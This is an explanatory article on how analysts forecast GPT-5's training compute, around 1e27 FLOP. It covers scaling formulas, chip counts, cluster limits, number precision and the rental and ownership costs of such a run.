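# Forecasting a GPT-5-scale training run: compute, cost and training approach at 1e27 FLOP

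## What was GPT-5 expected to be, and what does 1e27 FLOP mean?

GPT-5 is an AI system that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. It followed GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) in a line of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write text of their own. OpenAI does not disclose how much computation it puts into these models, so outsiders estimate the amount and try to forecast it before a release. They do this because the amount of computation in a training run largely determines its cost and the number of chips it needs, and for most of the GPT line's history, more computation also meant a more capable model.

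In spring 2025, *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted that OpenAI would spend around $2 billion on computing for GPT-5. That would buy about 1e27 FLOP, roughly fifty times the figure for GPT-4. The actual training run was much smaller. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor. To understand why 1e27 FLOP looked reasonable beforehand, readers need to know the unit, the stages of training and one formula.

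### The unit

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip performs it. The shorthand 1e27 means 10^27, or a one followed by 27 zeros. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, 1e27 FLOP is enough to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, and would take a standard laptop 30 million years. The first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

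Training compute usually means only the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has broad knowledge of the world but little practice at working through hard problems.

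Everything after that is post-training. For years, developers did only light post-training. They fine-tuned the base model on examples of good answers and then adjusted it to human ratings of its replies. OpenAI (2025) lists both methods in its system card for GPT-4.5. AI Futures Project puts this kind of post-training at under 5% of a model's training compute, so it counts GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as base models, although all three had some post-training.

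Reasoning models changed how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. Before the techniques behind these models, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers make such models mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning to answer a difficult problem. A program grades the answer, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Mathematics and coding came first because RL of this kind needs problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies also fine-tune models on solutions that their best models produce using a lot of compute, for instance by taking the most common answer out of a thousand attempts.

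Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one, rather than only on human text. The small model can end up almost as good and cost a fraction as much to run. OpenAI tends to sell its smaller models under the label "mini".

### From model size and data to compute

For pre-training, a short formula gives the compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training also requires a backward pass. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that this pass computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one to pass back to the previous layer. Each set takes as many operations as the forward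 pass, so the backward pass adds four, for a total of six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same approximation. It omits a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but this term is small when the text is short relative to the width of the network.

For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15e23 FLOP.

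Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token, called active parameters. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* applies this to GPT-4, using outside estimates of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The result is 2.2e25 FLOP, in line with the usual figure of about 2e25.

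The formula allows many combinations of N and D for the same C, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a big model briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and looked for the size that gave the lowest prediction error at each level of compute. They found that size and data should grow together, each roughly as the square root of compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size, with an exponent of 0.73, compared with the 0.46 to 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, depending on the method. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute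 as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%. A recent refit of the same data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives an exponent of 0.513. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, still teaches the square-root rule, along with a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

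Under this rule, a hundred times the compute supports a model ten times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model would need 1.27e26 FLOP at 1 trillion parameters and 1.3e28 at 10 trillion. If all 1e27 FLOP went to pre-training, the same projection would give about 2.8 trillion parameters and 60 trillion tokens. Because 1e27 is about 1,700 times Chinchilla's compute, small differences in the exponent matter. Their lowest estimate of the exponent, 0.46, gives a model of only about 1.2 trillion parameters. Developers also have a commercial reason to train smaller models than the rule recommends, because each user request then costs less to serve.

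### Three routes to roughly the same number

OpenAI's naming convention suggested how large GPT-5 should be. In a University of Tokyo talk quoted in the forum post *We're doing this new project called Stargate*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that each GPT number had been "very close to 100x" the one before, and that internally the company had gone as far as "maybe like a 4.5". Staff who trained GPT-4.5 described the same convention in a recorded discussion in April 2025, according to Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5*. Earlier models fit it loosely. If GPT-2 took about 1e21 FLOP, as Transformer's comparison implies, GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Half a number means a factor of ten, which matches a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute (quoted in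 Willison (2025), *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). That puts GPT-4.5 near 2e26 FLOP and a GPT-5 that followed the convention near 2e27.

However, there were signs that OpenAI was giving up this naming habit. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) reported on a roadmap Altman published in February 2025, in which the company planned to unify its models so that users would not have to choose between them. Such a product could be called GPT-5 regardless of its training compute. In Tokyo, Altman had also said that reinforcement learning was bringing much smaller models to benchmark results he would once have expected only from GPT-6, though only "in certain dimensions". If so, OpenAI had less need for a training run with a hundred times the compute.

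Another estimate extrapolates from the largest training runs by any company. Epoch AI estimated that their compute had been growing about fivefold a year, or doubling roughly every five months. A commenter on the prediction site Manifold applied this growth rate to Grok-3, which Epoch AI had put at 4.6e26 FLOP. GPT-5 seemed likely to arrive four to seven months after Grok-3, which gives between 8e26 and 1.2e27 FLOP. Starting from GPT-4, nearly two and a half years of growth at the same rate also gives about 1e27.

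The last method is to count chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many AI chips existed in the world, what share the leading AI company, modelled on OpenAI, could use, and how much of that share went to training runs, which he put at 40%. He estimated 1e27 FLOP for a run between October 2024 and May 2025. His forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and the group's figure for GPT-5 is based on the same body of work.

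The naming convention gives 2e27 FLOP, and the other two methods give about 1e27. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods overlap. Training runs grew fivefold a year because companies bought more and better chips, so the trend and the chip count measure much the same thing. Dean also checked his estimate of OpenAI's 2024 pre-training against the company's historical scaling. A more serious problem is that a chip count only shows how large a run OpenAI could do. Whether it would choose to do one that large depended on what else it could use the chips for and how fast it needed a product.

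### The AI Futures Project forecast

The group published its forecast after OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, but he took no part in the post, and the others considered his inside knowledge out of date. In most of the post, the group tries to work out which base model each OpenAI product was built on and which products came from distillation. It used two kinds of public evidence.

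One was the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. The group assumed that post-training cannot change this date, so if a reasoning model and a base model have different cutoffs, the first was very probably not built on the second. A shared cutoff does not show that two models have the same base. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are different base models, but Willison noted that both have a cutoff of October 2023.

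The other kind of evidence was the price OpenAI charged developers, since larger models cost more to run. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the $10 charged for GPT-4o. The group inferred that GPT-4.5 was only about five times as large, for two reasons. A bigger model has to be spread over more chips, which slows it down and makes its cost rise faster than its size, and OpenAI may have added a markup to discourage heavy use. The estimate is rough, and both adjustments are guesses about OpenAI's costs and motives.

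From these clues, the group concluded that the o3 OpenAI announced in December 2024 was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training, and that the o3 it released in April was a different model, built on the cheaper GPT-4.1. If so, OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model based on GPT-4.5. A new generation of Nvidia chips, in service since January 2025, would now make one feasible. OpenAI had pointed in this direction in *Introducing GPT-4.5*, where it wrote that pre-training and reasoning would "complement each other".

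Prices and cutoffs bear on the choice of base model. They have no bearing on the budget, which the group took from its own projections of OpenAI's spending: $2 billion, buying about 1e27 FLOP. It then asked how OpenAI would divide that sum, and answered with a wide range, from 20% to 90% for post-training. The low end came from DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model of January 2025 for which the group put the share at around 20%. For higher shares it could point to Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, who had written that companies were working to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to "hundreds of millions and billions". Within the range the group saw three options, and its percentages translate into these amounts:

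| Option | Post-training share | Pre-training | Post-training | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger base model | about 20% | 8e26 FLOP, $1.6 billion | 2e26 FLOP, $0.4 billion | 2 to 3 times the size of GPT-4.5 |
| Post-train GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size | about 50% | 5e26 FLOP, $1 billion | 5e26 FLOP, $1 billion | about the size of GPT-4.5 |
| Distil GPT-4.5 into a smaller base and post-train that | about 90% | 1e26 FLOP, $0.2 billion | 9e26 FLOP, $1.8 billion | between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |

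The model sizes roughly follow the square-root rule. If GPT-4.5 took 2e26 FLOP, then 8e26 is four times as much and supports a model twice as large, which is the bottom of the group's range. A budget of 5e26 supports a model about 1.6 times as large, which the group treats as the same size as GPT-4.5. Spending in the middle row also depends on whether OpenAI reused GPT-4.5 itself. If it did, it had already paid for the pre-training and could spend all the new money on post-training.

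The group thought the middle option "slightly more likely" because a larger base model and a multi-billion-dollar post-training run both looked considerably harder to carry out. It had reservations about GPT-4.5 as a starting point, so it also allowed for a new base model of similar size. GPT-4.5 had extensive knowledge and hallucinated less often than earlier models, but its benchmark results were weak for its size, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 broadly beat it. The group gave no probability for the middle option and no range around the $2 billion figure.

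### What the betting public expected

Forecasters had predicted GPT-4's training compute reasonably well. The Metaculus question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) was posted more than a year before the model's release. The community forecast 1.3e25 FLOP, and the question resolved at 2.1e25, about 1.6 times the forecast.

For GPT-5 the corresponding question was Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a small market in which people bet mostly with play money. It was to resolve on OpenAI's own figure or, failing that, on the first credible estimate in a public database of models, and operations at any numerical precision counted. In June 2025, about two months before the release, the probabilities stood as follows:

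| Compute used to train GPT-5 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5e25 FLOP | 1.1% |
| 5e25 to 1.5e26 | 10% |
| 1.5e26 to 4.5e26 | 28% |
| 4.5e26 to 1.4e27 | 31% |
| 1.4e27 to 4e27 | 22% |
| More than 4e27 | 7% |

Bettors thought the most likely range was the one containing the AI Futures Project's figure of 1e27 FLOP, but they gave it less than a one-in-three chance. Their median was around 6.5e26, somewhat below that figure. They gave a 22% chance to the range containing 2e27, the figure based on the naming convention. They gave a 39% chance to anything under 4.5e26, which would have made GPT-5 a smaller training run than Grok-3.

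## How many chips, and how long, does 1e27 FLOP take?

The formula 6 × N × D gives the compute of a run from the size of the model and the amount of data. OpenAI publishes neither for its recent models. Analysts often know more about the chips a company uses, and these lead to the same quantity by another route:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that is never idle. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data from memory and results from other chips, so they achieve only a share of the peak, called utilisation. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's architecture where it can, because the hardware method needs an assumption about utilisation.

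The formula can be checked against GPT-4. Leaked data reported by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3e14 FLOP/s, so 95 days of training at 40% utilisation comes to about 2.5e25 FLOP. This is slightly above the 2.2e25 calculated from model size and data. At 35% utilisation, the two methods would give about the same result.

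Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation it performs 4e14 useful operations a second, so 1e27 FLOP takes 2.5e12 chip-seconds, or about 694 million chip-hours. That is 289 days on 100,000 chips or 145 days on 200,000. On 100,000 chips, the run takes 231 days at 50% utilisation and 386 days at 30%.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, has a peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s per chip in GB200 systems. At the same 40% utilisation, the run takes 278 million chip-hours, or 116 days on 100,000 chips. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak, which would cut the time to 58 days if utilisation stayed at 40%, but Nvidia has measured that utilisation falls.

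### Number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a few digits of precision. With fewer bits per number, a chip can multiply more numbers at once and has less data to move, but each number is less precise. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the peak speed of Blackwell chips is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit. In 4-bit, it is four times the 16-bit speed on the GB200 and six times on its successor, the GB300.

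These peaks apply only to matrix multiplication, but training also involves other work. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia measured training speeds for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The table shows how long 100,000 chips would take to perform 1e27 FLOP at an assumed 40% utilisation and at Nvidia's measured speeds.

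| Chip and format | Days at 40% utilisation | Measured FLOP/s per chip | Days at measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 289 | – | – |
| H100, 8-bit | 145 | 3.7e14 | 315 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 116 | 8.6e14 | 135 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 58 | 1.05e15 | 110 |
| GB300, 8-bit | – | 1.23e15 | 94 |

On the GB200, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit raised training speed by 22%, while utilisation fell from 34% to 21%. Matrix multiplication takes less than half of DeepSeek-V3's training time. If it took exactly half, doubling its speed would cut the total time by a quarter, making training 33% faster at best. Converting numbers between formats uses up some of that gain, and the CPU can't send instructions fast enough to keep up with the faster chips. A dense model, which has no experts, should gain more, since matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the training time for Meta's Llama 3 405B. Nvidia ran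 these tests on 256 Blackwell chips or 1,024 H100s, so the results don't reflect the problems of very large clusters.

The practical gain from 4-bit training has also been small so far. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a model with about 4 billion parameters, reports that 4-bit training was roughly 20% faster overall than 16-bit training.

The other concern is accuracy, because a 4-bit number can take only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's format makes this workable by dividing numbers into blocks of 16 and scaling each block so that its largest number lands near the top of the range. During training, the software also rounds some values up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel on average. Even so, training broke down when Nvidia used 4-bit numbers in every linear layer. These layers do most of the multiplication, and Nvidia kept about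 16% of them in 16-bit to avoid the problem.

With these measures, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. The 4-bit model's prediction error was less than 1% higher for most of the run and a little over 1.5% higher at the end. It also did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects this gap is noise in the tests.

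Nvidia has since used 4-bit training on larger models. It pre-trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 12 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion, on 20 trillion. To measure the loss of accuracy, Nvidia copied Ultra at three points in training, continued each copy in 16-bit and compared the results. The 4-bit model's error was on average less than 0.4% higher. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) had reported a gap of just under 0.6% for a model with 8 billion active parameters, so the gap does not seem to grow with size. Ultra's training became unstable at one point, but so did a 16-bit copy, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

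Nvidia calls this the largest demonstration of accurate 4-bit training to date. The run took about 6.6e24 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, roughly 1/150 of 1e27. DeepSeek was more cautious with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose bigger version was a somewhat larger run, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek introduced 4-bit numbers only during post-training and only for part of the model. There they mainly save memory, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

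A company planning a 1e27 FLOP run in early 2025 could realistically have trained in either 16-bit or 8-bit precision. Meta had used 16-bit for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had published an 8-bit recipe with DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024. In September 2025, Nvidia described 8-bit training as widely adopted.

Number format also affects what a compute figure means. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas Dean states his forecasts in 16-bit operations. If a company switches a cluster from 16-bit to 8-bit and runs it for the same number of days, Epoch AI's count goes up even though the hardware and cost stay the same.

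### Limits on the length of a run and the size of a cluster

A developer short of chips could in principle train for longer. In its 2024 analysis of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months. It thought runs of more than a year unlikely, because developers keep finding better training methods and must start a new run to use them. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 72 days. 100,000 H100s were too few to reach 1e27 FLOP within Epoch AI's nine-month limit, since they would take 289 days, slightly more than nine months, even without breakdowns. Finishing in 100 days would take about 289,000 H100s or 116,000 GB200 chips.

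The 289,000 H100s would need between 400 and 490 megawatts of power, compared with 27 megawatts for Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total per chip to 1,700 watts by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, or about 1,380 by the formula now in its database guide. Blackwell chips do about one and a half times as much computation per watt, by Dean's figures. Power on this scale was available in some places. Amazon, for example, had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside one of its data centre campuses in Pennsylvania. It was harder to have the power, buildings and chips all ready at one site by early 2025.

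The chips also have to work together on a single model. Developers usually run many copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over thousands of chips. Each replica processes its own share of the data, and after each step the replicas exchange results so that they all update their parameters identically. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on a cluster that fills several buildings. A message between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack. Chips within a replica communicate constantly, so Meta keeps each replica inside one building and uses the links between buildings only for the exchange between replicas.

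Breakdowns become a serious problem at this size. *Mycroft* (2025) reports that Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for 100,000 chips. In ordinary training, one failed chip stops all the others, and restarting the whole cluster took Meta up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of work in every 18, or 44% of the time. On about 32,000 chips, the share was 95% to 97%.

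Meta's remedy is to stop only the replica with the faulty chip while the others keep training. Once repaired, the replica copies the current parameters from the others and rejoins. This cut the lost time per failure to about 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%. Meta tested the effect on model quality with only 256 chips and extrapolated, so the evidence that the method doesn't reduce quality at full scale is indirect.

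Utilisation figures from short tests leave out this lost time. If Meta's failure rates applied, the 116-day run on 100,000 GB200 chips would take about 260 days with ordinary restarts and 145 days with the new method. Some faults are also hard to notice. On the 32,000-chip cluster, seven faulty servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, and engineers took several hours to several days to trace each one.

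If no single site is large enough, a company can connect several. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4.5. In the company's recorded discussion of the model, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster". He also said the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance. Transformer reports that xAI's Colossus in Memphis was probably the only single data centre with enough chips for a 1e27 run in 2025, so OpenAI would have had to accept the lower efficiency of training across sites.

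Training runs also have an absolute size limit, because their steps must run in sequence and each takes a minimum time. Epoch AI estimates this limit to be at least 3e30 FLOP, thousands of times more than 1e27.

### Working backwards from GPT-4.5

The same formula gives a compute estimate for GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had trained before GPT-5. Epoch AI considers the evidence on the model's cluster and training time better than any direct evidence on its compute. From satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of the site, Epoch infers that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It thinks training probably ran from May to September 2024, and allows for 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

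At 40% utilisation, 40,000 chips perform 1.2e26 FLOP in 90 days, and 100,000 chips perform 5.7e26 in 165 days, so GPT-4.5 took between about 1e26 and 6e26 FLOP. This range combines the low ends of the chip and duration estimates, and the high ends of both, so the true figure is more likely to lie inside it than the percentiles suggest. The range includes both the figure of 2e26, ten times GPT-4's compute, and Dean's estimate of about 3e26, based on 100,000 H100s running for four months.

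The figure could be higher for two reasons. Satellite images of Goodyear would miss any chips that OpenAI used elsewhere, and Tootoonchian's account of several clusters is consistent with there being some. When OpenAI released the model, it also hinted that it had trained in a lower-precision format. In that case the operation count would be higher, though Nvidia's measurements suggest it would be well short of double.

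A run of 1e27 FLOP would have used about two to eight times as much compute as GPT-4.5's. At twice the compute, OpenAI could have used the same kind of cluster with a modest number of extra chips, but at eight times it would have needed a different kind of cluster.

### Counting the world's chips

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 starts instead with the world's stock of AI chips. To add up different kinds of chip, he converted them into H100-equivalents based on their peak processing speed.

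He calculated the world total from chip production. Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023, by his estimate, and had around 60% of the market, which gives 2 million from all makers. Production rose to 5 million in 2024, and the cumulative stock reached 10 million by March 2025. He expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of 1.65 from making more chips and 1.35 from making better ones. The bottlenecks to making more chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

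He then derived the leading company's share from reports of OpenAI's spending on computing. That spending implied that OpenAI rented about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024 and 460,000 by the end of the year, or roughly 5% of the world's stock. He used 6% for October 2024 to May 2025.

If 40% of this compute goes to training runs, that is 10 million × 6% × 40%, or 240,000 H100-equivalents. They would perform about 1.5e27 FLOP in eight months at the 30% utilisation Dean uses for annual budgets. His table gives 1e27 for the run, somewhat less than his own inputs imply.

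His budget for the whole of 2025 is much larger. He expected the company to average 1 million H100-equivalents over the year, enough for 1e28 FLOP. Training runs would get 40% of that, split equally between pre-training and post-training, or 2e27 FLOP each. A run that finished in May could use only a small part of this, because most of the new chips would arrive later.

Assuming a share of 5% instead of 6%, and 30% for training instead of 40%, lowers the result by more than a third. The training fraction is the least certain assumption, and Dean labels the part of his forecast that contains it "a best guess not an informed forecast". That fraction also covers everything the company trains. OpenAI released o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 between February and May 2025, and any compute it used on them in those eight months was not available for GPT-5. The 1e27 figure is best understood as an upper limit,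 which one model could reach only if it used almost all of the training compute.

### Half of OpenAI's chips

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 run would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to dedicate about half its chips to the run for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

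The hardware formula supports him. Half the fleet, or 250,000 chips, would perform 7.8e26 FLOP in three months if all of them were H100s, and would need 116 days to reach 1e27. OpenAI also had to serve its users, which one estimate in Transformer's article puts at 44% of its compute. That would leave 280,000 chips for everything else. A run on 250,000 of them would leave only 30,000 for all other training and for the experiments that prepare the next model. OpenAI's naming convention implied a run of 2e27 FLOP, and finishing that in three months would have taken more chips than the company had.

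Dean's 240,000 H100-equivalents for training are close to You's half of the fleet, but Dean spreads the work over eight months and includes post-training. That schedule is easier to carry out, since OpenAI would not have to stop its other projects all at once. Dean put experiments at only 5% of compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI was short of compute for experiments when it developed GPT-5. If so, the 40% for training runs was too high.

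The chips' location was another obstacle. Dean himself noted that OpenAI seemed to have only one cluster of about 100,000 H100s and rented the rest from at least three providers. He doubted that the sites were connected well enough for a larger run in 2024, though he expected the company to try training across two or three data centres later. On the single cluster, 1e27 FLOP would have taken the full 289 days.

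So the run was physically possible in the first half of 2025, but only if OpenAI gave up most of its other development work or accepted a long delay. Waiting would have made the run much easier. In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would have well over a million GPUs online by the end of the year, though Epoch AI suspects that this total included older A100s. With a million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the fleet could complete 1e27 FLOP in 116 days. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

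## What would such a run cost?

Published figures for the cost of training GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, both from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Sam Altman said it cost "more than" $100 million, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). All three figures can be right because they cover different costs.

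The cost of renting chips for the final run is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price of a chip. For a company that owns its chips, the cost is the value they lose during the run plus the electricity they use. Building the data centre costs far more than either, but it can be used for years after the run. The most inclusive figure is the cost of the whole development programme, including experiments, failed runs, data and salaries.

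The $40 million figure for GPT-4 covers electricity and the hardware's loss of value, while the $800 million figure is the hardware's purchase price. Renting the hardware would have cost about $80 million if GPT-4 was typical of the models Cottier and colleagues studied. Altman's figure looks more like a development cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's experiments and final run cost $90 million in total, excluding salaries.

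### Two billion dollars of rent

The $2 billion that the AI Futures Project forecast for GPT-5 covers only computing, which OpenAI rented. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024. At 40% utilisation, 1e27 FLOP takes 694 million H100-hours, which cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour and $2.1 billion at $3.

These prices are consistent with the market at the time. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost using a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, around an industry norm of $2. OpenAI's later spending implies a similar price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company went from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year. If the growth rate was constant, OpenAI had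 about 900,000 on average and paid about $2 an hour for each.

The AI Futures Project's two figures imply a price of $2.88 per H100-hour at 40% utilisation, or $2.16 at the 30% that Dean uses for annual budgets, though the group did not publish an hourly price. The lower price is closer to what OpenAI seems to have paid, so the group may have assumed low utilisation rather than expensive chips. Utilisation matters about as much as price. The run would cost $1.1 billion at $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, and $2.8 billion at $3 and 30%.

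Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a similar result. GPT-4 cost $40 million in lost value and electricity, so the fifty times as much compute forecast for GPT-5 would cost $2 billion at the same rate. But computing also gets cheaper. Meyer reports an estimate by Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 a year. Over the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that reduces the figure to about $1.1 billion, or $2.1 billion when doubled to convert to rent.

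### Building the data centre

A campus with 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion to build. A three-month training run on it performs about 3e26 FLOP and takes 218 million chip-hours, which cost about $500 million at $2.30 each. The run costs a tenth as much as the campus because the chips remain in use afterwards for experiments, later models or users' requests.

Reaching 1e27 FLOP on this campus would take 289 days and about $1.6 billion worth of computing time. To finish in 100 days, OpenAI would have needed 289,000 H100s, and building capacity for that many costs about $14 billion. Blackwell chips lower the cost. The first two buildings of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were to have about 100,000 of them by summer 2025, at a cost of around $6 billion. These chips could complete the run in 116 days at 40% utilisation.

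OpenAI's cloud providers pay for the construction, but OpenAI can't rent 100,000 chips for three months and then give them back. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), AI companies renting at this scale sign four- or five-year contracts for sites of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, and they have a say in the design. The provider then borrows against the contract to buy the hardware. At $2 an hour per chip, a four-year contract for 100,000 H100s is worth $7 billion, which is more than the campus costs to build. A company therefore has to commit to that much to do a $500 million training run.

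### The cost to an owner

Cottier and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Stanford, worked out how to price a run on chips the developer already owns. They studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each model, they looked up the price of the chips, then added the cost of the rest of the server and the network connecting the servers.

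The next step is to decide how much of that purchase price to charge to one run. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, so Cottier and colleagues tied the loss to the historical improvement in what a dollar of GPU can do. By this measure, a chip is worth 72% of its original price after one year. The cost of the hardware for a run is then:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

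There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years. The factor 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value at the start of the run. It is slightly higher than the 28% lost over a full year because the loss shrinks as the value falls.

A run of 1e27 FLOP on H100s takes about 79,000 chip-years. The $5 billion campus works out at $50,000 per chip, including the buildings. At that price, the formula puts the cost of the run at $1.3 billion if the chips are new. But by January 2025 the H100 had been out for more than two years, and under the formula, each one would be worth about $24,000. The same run would then cost $0.6 billion, plus electricity.

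Renting costs more than owning because the price also covers the provider's interest payments and profit. SemiAnalysis reports that providers typically lock in yearly returns in the teens on the largest contracts. Cottier and colleagues found that pricing a run at cloud rates gave about twice the owner's cost across the models they studied. They consider the owner's cost more accurate for large developers because these developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

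On average, 44% of the owner's cost went on the AI chips, 29% on the rest of the server, 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed that experiments and other development work raised total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Staff made up 29% to 49% of this full cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because, for most of the models, the researchers assumed that a typical listed contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model. They also left out data centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

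Their best-known result is that the owner's cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on cloud prices showed nearly the same rate. At that pace, the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

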